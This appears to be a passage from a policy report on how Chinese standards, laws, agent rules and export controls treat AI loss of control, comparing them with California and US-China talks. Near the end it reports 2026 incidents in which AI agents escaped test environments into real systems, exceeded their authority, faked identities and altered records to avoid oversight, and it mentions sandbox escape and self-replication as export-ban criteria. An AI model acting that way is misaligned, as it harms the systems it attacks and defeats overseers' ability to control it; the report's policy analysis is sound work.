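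Standards will take time to catch up with the framework. TC260 took just over two years to turn its first draft of the generative AI requirements into a national standard in force, and it now replaces the framework every year. That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, was published while version 1.0 was current, and version 2.0 came out before the standard took effect. The draft grading standard was still under consultation or revision when version 3.0 appeared. The agent standard is the committee's next chance to turn the new material into duties, and as a mandatory standard it would have force without registration.

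### Duties in each instrument

The table applies the opening section's test for a concrete duty, whether or not the instrument is binding.

| Instrument | Status | Loss of control | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (February 2024) | Technical document, yardstick for registration | Warning only | Warning about malware and weapons, no test | Duty, aimed at the safety of content |
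| Draft Standards System (January 2025) | Planning document, draft for comment | No duty | Has a branch for testing, no duty | No duty |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, in force, used for registration | Not mentioned | Tests of content only | Duty, aimed at content and attacks |
| GB/T 45652-2025, as drafted in 2024 | Recommended, final text not public by December 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Duty to monitor the data, not the model |
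| Draft guide on AI applications (January 2026) | Advisory, draft for comment | Duty to plan takeover and shutdown | Tests of content, machinery and decisions | Duty to monitor and retest every year |
| TC260-005 (2026) | Technical document | Human control as a minimum requirement | Not among its principles | Not among its principles |
| Draft grading standard (July 2026) | Recommended standard, not yet final | Autonomy counts towards the grade | No test of abilities reported | No duty reported |
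| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advisory | Agent identities and human approval | General call for testing | Testing throughout a system's life |

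## From technical standards to binding law

By late November 2026, Chinese authorities had included AI in a statute and issued several sets of binding rules for companies. None of these rules requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities or report when a model has evaded oversight. The closest requirements concern unlabelled videos, companion chatbots, phones with built-in agents and technology exports.

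### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) adopted an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, six weeks after TC260 released Framework 2.0. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*). According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment has 14 articles and adds a new Article 20 on AI to the law.

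Most of Article 20 commits the state to supporting the industry, including basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The part on safety commits it to a regime that "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", in the law firm Haynes Boone's translation. The final sentence supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

Any duty in the article falls on the state. Legislators did not specify which ministry should monitor AI risks, which risks it should look for or how often it should assess them. The article places no obligations on companies, so they can't breach it and face no penalty under it. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* describes the AI provisions as policy and regulatory goals and notes that network operators' obligations have not changed.

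The amendment raised the fines for breaching the law's existing duties to as much as 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. If a badly supervised AI agent shut down a power company's control network, the regulator could fine the company for failing to protect its network, but it could not use Article 20 to fine the company for failing to test the agent.

On the opening section's scale, the clause is a shared word in a very high-ranking document. It may matter more later, because CAC can now cite it as the legal basis for a measure on monitoring or assessing AI risks. Caixin Global (2025) interprets the amendment as a turn towards sector-specific regulation while China has no unified AI law. A CAC official quoted in Huanqiu's *促进人工智能健康发展* (2026) said the amendment clarifies both support for AI development and safety provisions.

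### Labels on AI-generated content

CAC and three other bodies issued the labelling measures in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September that year, along with the mandatory standard that sets the form of the labels. Providers must put a visible or audible mark on synthetic content that could mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and warn viewers about material that appears to come from AI. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove the marks.

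The labelling measures target deception through faked videos, rumours and fraud. They create enforceable monitoring after release, but platforms monitor the content rather than the model. If a chatbot gave a user a correct recipe for a toxin, its provider would still comply with the measures as long as it marked the text as AI-generated.

Regulators seem to enforce these rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that CAC sanctioned several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. The article is a weak source, since its summary describes the voluntary Framework 3.0 as mandating controls, but the reported penalties are plausible because an inspector can check for missing labels just by opening the app.

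### Companion chatbots

CAC's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as virtual girlfriends. Their best-known provision bans AI partners for minors (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

CAC's December 2025 draft required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation. Providers also had to carry out a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

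This draft provides for human takeover, an assessment, and monitoring during operation, which correspond to the scientists' three ideas. But the takeover protects a user in crisis, the number of users triggers the assessment regardless of the model's capabilities, and much of the monitoring is of the user's state of mind.

The closest overlap with the scientific texts is persuasion, which the International AI Safety Report lists as a capability relevant to loss of control. CAC's draft barred providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. This rule addresses a company's intentions, so a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it would be harder to catch, although a provider watching for dependent users might notice the effects.

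### Why content and consumers came first

Sheehan and Singer see control of political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers playing a supplementary role. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found the same priorities almost a year later. It concludes that proposals framed around loss of control are unlikely to win much support from Chinese regulators.

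One reason is that CAC began as a regulator of online information, so it already had staff, inspection routines and lists of forbidden content when chatbots arrived. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI extended that system to AI providers, treating them as a new kind of publisher. No Chinese ministry has comparable experience regulating models that deceive their developers.

Content is also much easier to judge. An official can quickly check whether a video has a label, but specialists still disagree about how to test models for deception, which makes rules against it hard to enforce. Consumer harms also produce complaints, such as those from parents whose child uses a chatbot that flirts with them. A model that can copy itself produces no such complaints until it harms someone.

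Cost also matters, because labels and pop-up reminders are cheap, whereas a company required to withhold a dangerous model could lose its place in the market. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. So does the order of the promises in Article 20, which puts research and computing power before safety.

On 27 November 2026, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported a draft from the National Data Administration that would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or departs from mainstream values. Companies would also need an emergency procedure and a channel for complaints. Those that had taken reasonable measures could ask for reduced liability. The draft concerns output, but officials could offer the same incentive to developers who test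 for dangerous abilities.

### Rules for AI agents

The joint opinions on AI agents that CAC and two other bodies issued in May 2026 have a mainly commercial aim. According to 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規* (2026), the three bodies want new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027, and they list 19 typical uses, from manufacturing to government services.

The safety provisions are more concrete than those in earlier policy. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls for high-risk fields such as healthcare, and self-regulation for low-risk ones. The authorities also plan a national platform to give agents digital identities. Despite the headline, these are policy opinions rather than regulations, so the filing and recall duties will bind companies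 only after a ministry writes them into a measure or a mandatory standard.

The opinions also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. In that list, the phrase most naturally means an agent malfunctioning at work, though it could also cover an agent that resists intervention. The demand that developers be able to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour would help in either case.

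Xue Lan, a co-author of the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks, was among the experts who commented on the opinions. He said that clear rules reduce market uncertainty and build the trust needed for large-scale use, an argument for safety that officials focused on development can accept.

The planned mandatory standard on AI agents is the most likely route to a legally binding duty. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that officials had approved the project by late July, when standard setters also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. According to etnet, the market regulator published seven recommended standards in June for connecting agents and intends to make the one on identity codes mandatory later.

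AI Safety in China expected alarm over OpenClaw, an agent with deep access to its user's computer, to speed up the standards work considerably. That alarm was mostly about hijacked agents and leaked data. A standard written in response would probably limit what an agent may access, which is also a sensible defence against an agent that misbehaves without being hijacked.

The industry ministry moved faster with a notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with agents installed. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) describes four sets of tasks, and two of them resemble what the scientists recommend:

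- Before a device gets network access, testers check that the agent and the device work together properly. The company also assesses the risk of fraud and has its anti-fraud capabilities evaluated.
- Before sending out an upgrade to an agent, the company files a plan with the ministry that covers timing, scale, user groups and data security. It reports afterwards, and can offer the upgrade as a formal service only after an expert assessment.

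A ministerial notice ranks below a departmental measure, but this one has force because manufacturers need network approval to sell phones. It requires a test before release, a gradual rollout and a new review when the system changes. The scientists ask for much the same procedure for frontier models, but the notice's test is about fraud, so an agent that could find and exploit software flaws by itself might pass.

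An industry pledge now includes the circuit breaker, one of Framework 2.0's mechanisms for extreme situations. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, promised risk assessment, monitoring in operation and automatic cut-offs to prevent agents from exceeding their authority or even losing behavioural control. The pledge, dated 4 November, is voluntary, so this industry support does not give the circuit breaker legal force.

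### Capability thresholds in export control

Among Chinese rule-makers, trade officials have come closest to setting a threshold for dangerous abilities. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence.

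Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that one of the proposed bans covers AI with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. Self-replication was already part of version 1.0's warning about uncontrollable AI, and in the proposed ban it appears as something officials expect companies to measure.

The draft also requires licences for the core technology of frontier models, including their weights. A model counts as frontier if it meets any one of three criteria. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these criteria with the Chinese models of late October.

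| Criterion | Draft threshold | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 |
| World-leading ability | Top ten in public evaluations, on any of several measures | Depends on the ranking, which the draft leaves open |

The computing figure matches the one in California's frontier AI law and is ten times the European Union's. Parameter count and ranking are poor guides to danger, because developers choose how many parameters to use and a model can enter a top ten by being popular. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and classes the controls on cyber capabilities as state security measures.

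The ministries also cite safety. In the Q&A that IT之家 reproduces, the commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control at all times and to prevent technology from getting out of control ("技术失控") or spreading improperly. *Shikong* (失控) here has the sense that Framework 2.0 uses for weapons knowledge, where the danger is that the wrong people obtain it.

Most of these measures were still proposals in November. The public comment period closed on 15 November, according to IT之家, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the bans and licences as drafts. But since 16 October, exporters have been legally required to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

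The registration duty could also lead exporters to test their models' capabilities. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a company can't know whether its model escapes sandboxes at a high rate without testing it. But a company that sells only in China doesn't have this reason to test. A company that serves foreign customers over the internet doesn't either, because the commerce ministry does not count access through an API or an app as exporting the model.

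The ministries propose to treat open models leniently, excluding technology that is already public and granting automatic licences for open-sourcing AI. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to release models above the thresholds before the list becomes final. If they do, the rule will have briefly encouraged the kind of release that worries people about open weights. Colville leaves open whether automatic licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control China's open models.

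These controls have an obvious gap as safety rules. A Chinese company may build a model that replicates itself and run it in a data centre in Guizhou without breaching the export list, but the scientists' concern about self-replication applies wherever the model is.

### The general AI law and the Five-Year Plan

China has no general AI law. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft among the bills it was preparing for the NPC Standing Committee, but later plans used vaguer language. Officials returned to the subject repeatedly in 2026:

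- In March, the NPC Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI and other fields, according to etnet.
- The State Council's plan of 11 May promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), this promise is in the preface, and AI is absent from the 14 draft laws that the State Council intended to submit.
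- Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng named the subject as a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
- On 31 July, a planning agency spokesman said the government would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, as IT之家 reported.
- Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the same promise after a press conference on 3 November, and noted that there was still no unified national law.

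In November, officials repeated their May promise to accelerate work on the law, which may reflect disagreement about what it should contain. Their usual phrase, "healthy development", favours a law that promotes the industry, and none of the announcements mentions frontier models or loss of control.

Meanwhile, cities and provinces are experimenting with their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in the state-run news magazine Liaowang, presents local AI legislation as a way to explore the path towards national rules on AI safety. Local rules bind companies within their territory, but a city that wants to attract AI firms has little reason to be the first to demand expensive tests.

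In October 2025, party leaders issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They called for stronger AI governance and for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. They also called for spreading AI throughout the economy and named AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. Ministries will draft rules to carry out these instructions and may cite them for years, but the plan itself does not bind developers.

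Sheehan and Singer predicted that China would turn guidance into binding tools faster than the United States. So far the prediction has held for some subjects, including labelling, and failed for others. TC260 published its plan for AI standards in January 2025, and labelling standards were in effect by September. The American NIST framework is older than TC260's, but Congress has never made it mandatory.

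California had binding rules on extreme AI risks before China did. According to Mills, the state's frontier AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to a million dollars. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer. At the end of November, China's nearest equivalents were a mandatory agent standard that officials were still drafting and an export list that was not yet final.

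### Whether the events of 2026 changed the rules

In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into real systems, including those of Hugging Face. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, CAC's Wang Lihong says the incidents highlighted the risk of advanced models losing control. She lists this as one of five challenges, along with the "technological hegemony" of countries that restrict supply chains.

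The most detailed Chinese response came from CAICT. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at its AI institute, wrote in *AI越界警示* (2026) that the incidents do not prove AI is generally out of control, let alone that it has a consciousness of its own. But when CAICT reproduced the behaviour, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Some models in the disclosed incidents had also faked identities or altered records to avoid oversight.

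Hu's proposals are close to the international scientific texts. She wants independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, new assessments after major updates or added permissions, better incident reporting, and protections that do not depend on the model's own restraint. She also distinguishes what a model can do from whether it stays within its limits, and wants both tested. She concedes that Chinese methods for testing high-risk autonomy and for continuous monitoring after deployment still need work.

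These are an expert's recommendations in a state newspaper. No Chinese authority had turned them into a rule by late November, and there is no evidence that the incidents had led to a binding domestic duty on loss of control, capability testing or monitoring of a model's own conduct. The incidents may have shaped the export list, which included sandbox escapes three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But cyber officials had other reasons to worry about such models, and the ministries did not cite the incident in their explanation.

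The talks with Washington have produced even less in writing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed at their September 2026 summit on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Before they met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides expected to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually influence Chinese standards, but it does not require developers to test anything.

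The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi asked for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China had the idea before the dialogue. Xi used almost the same words at the World AI Conference in July, and the Chinese government had put them in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

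The incident channel might still force a change in domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without authorisation. CAC's current reporting rules do not clearly cover that case.
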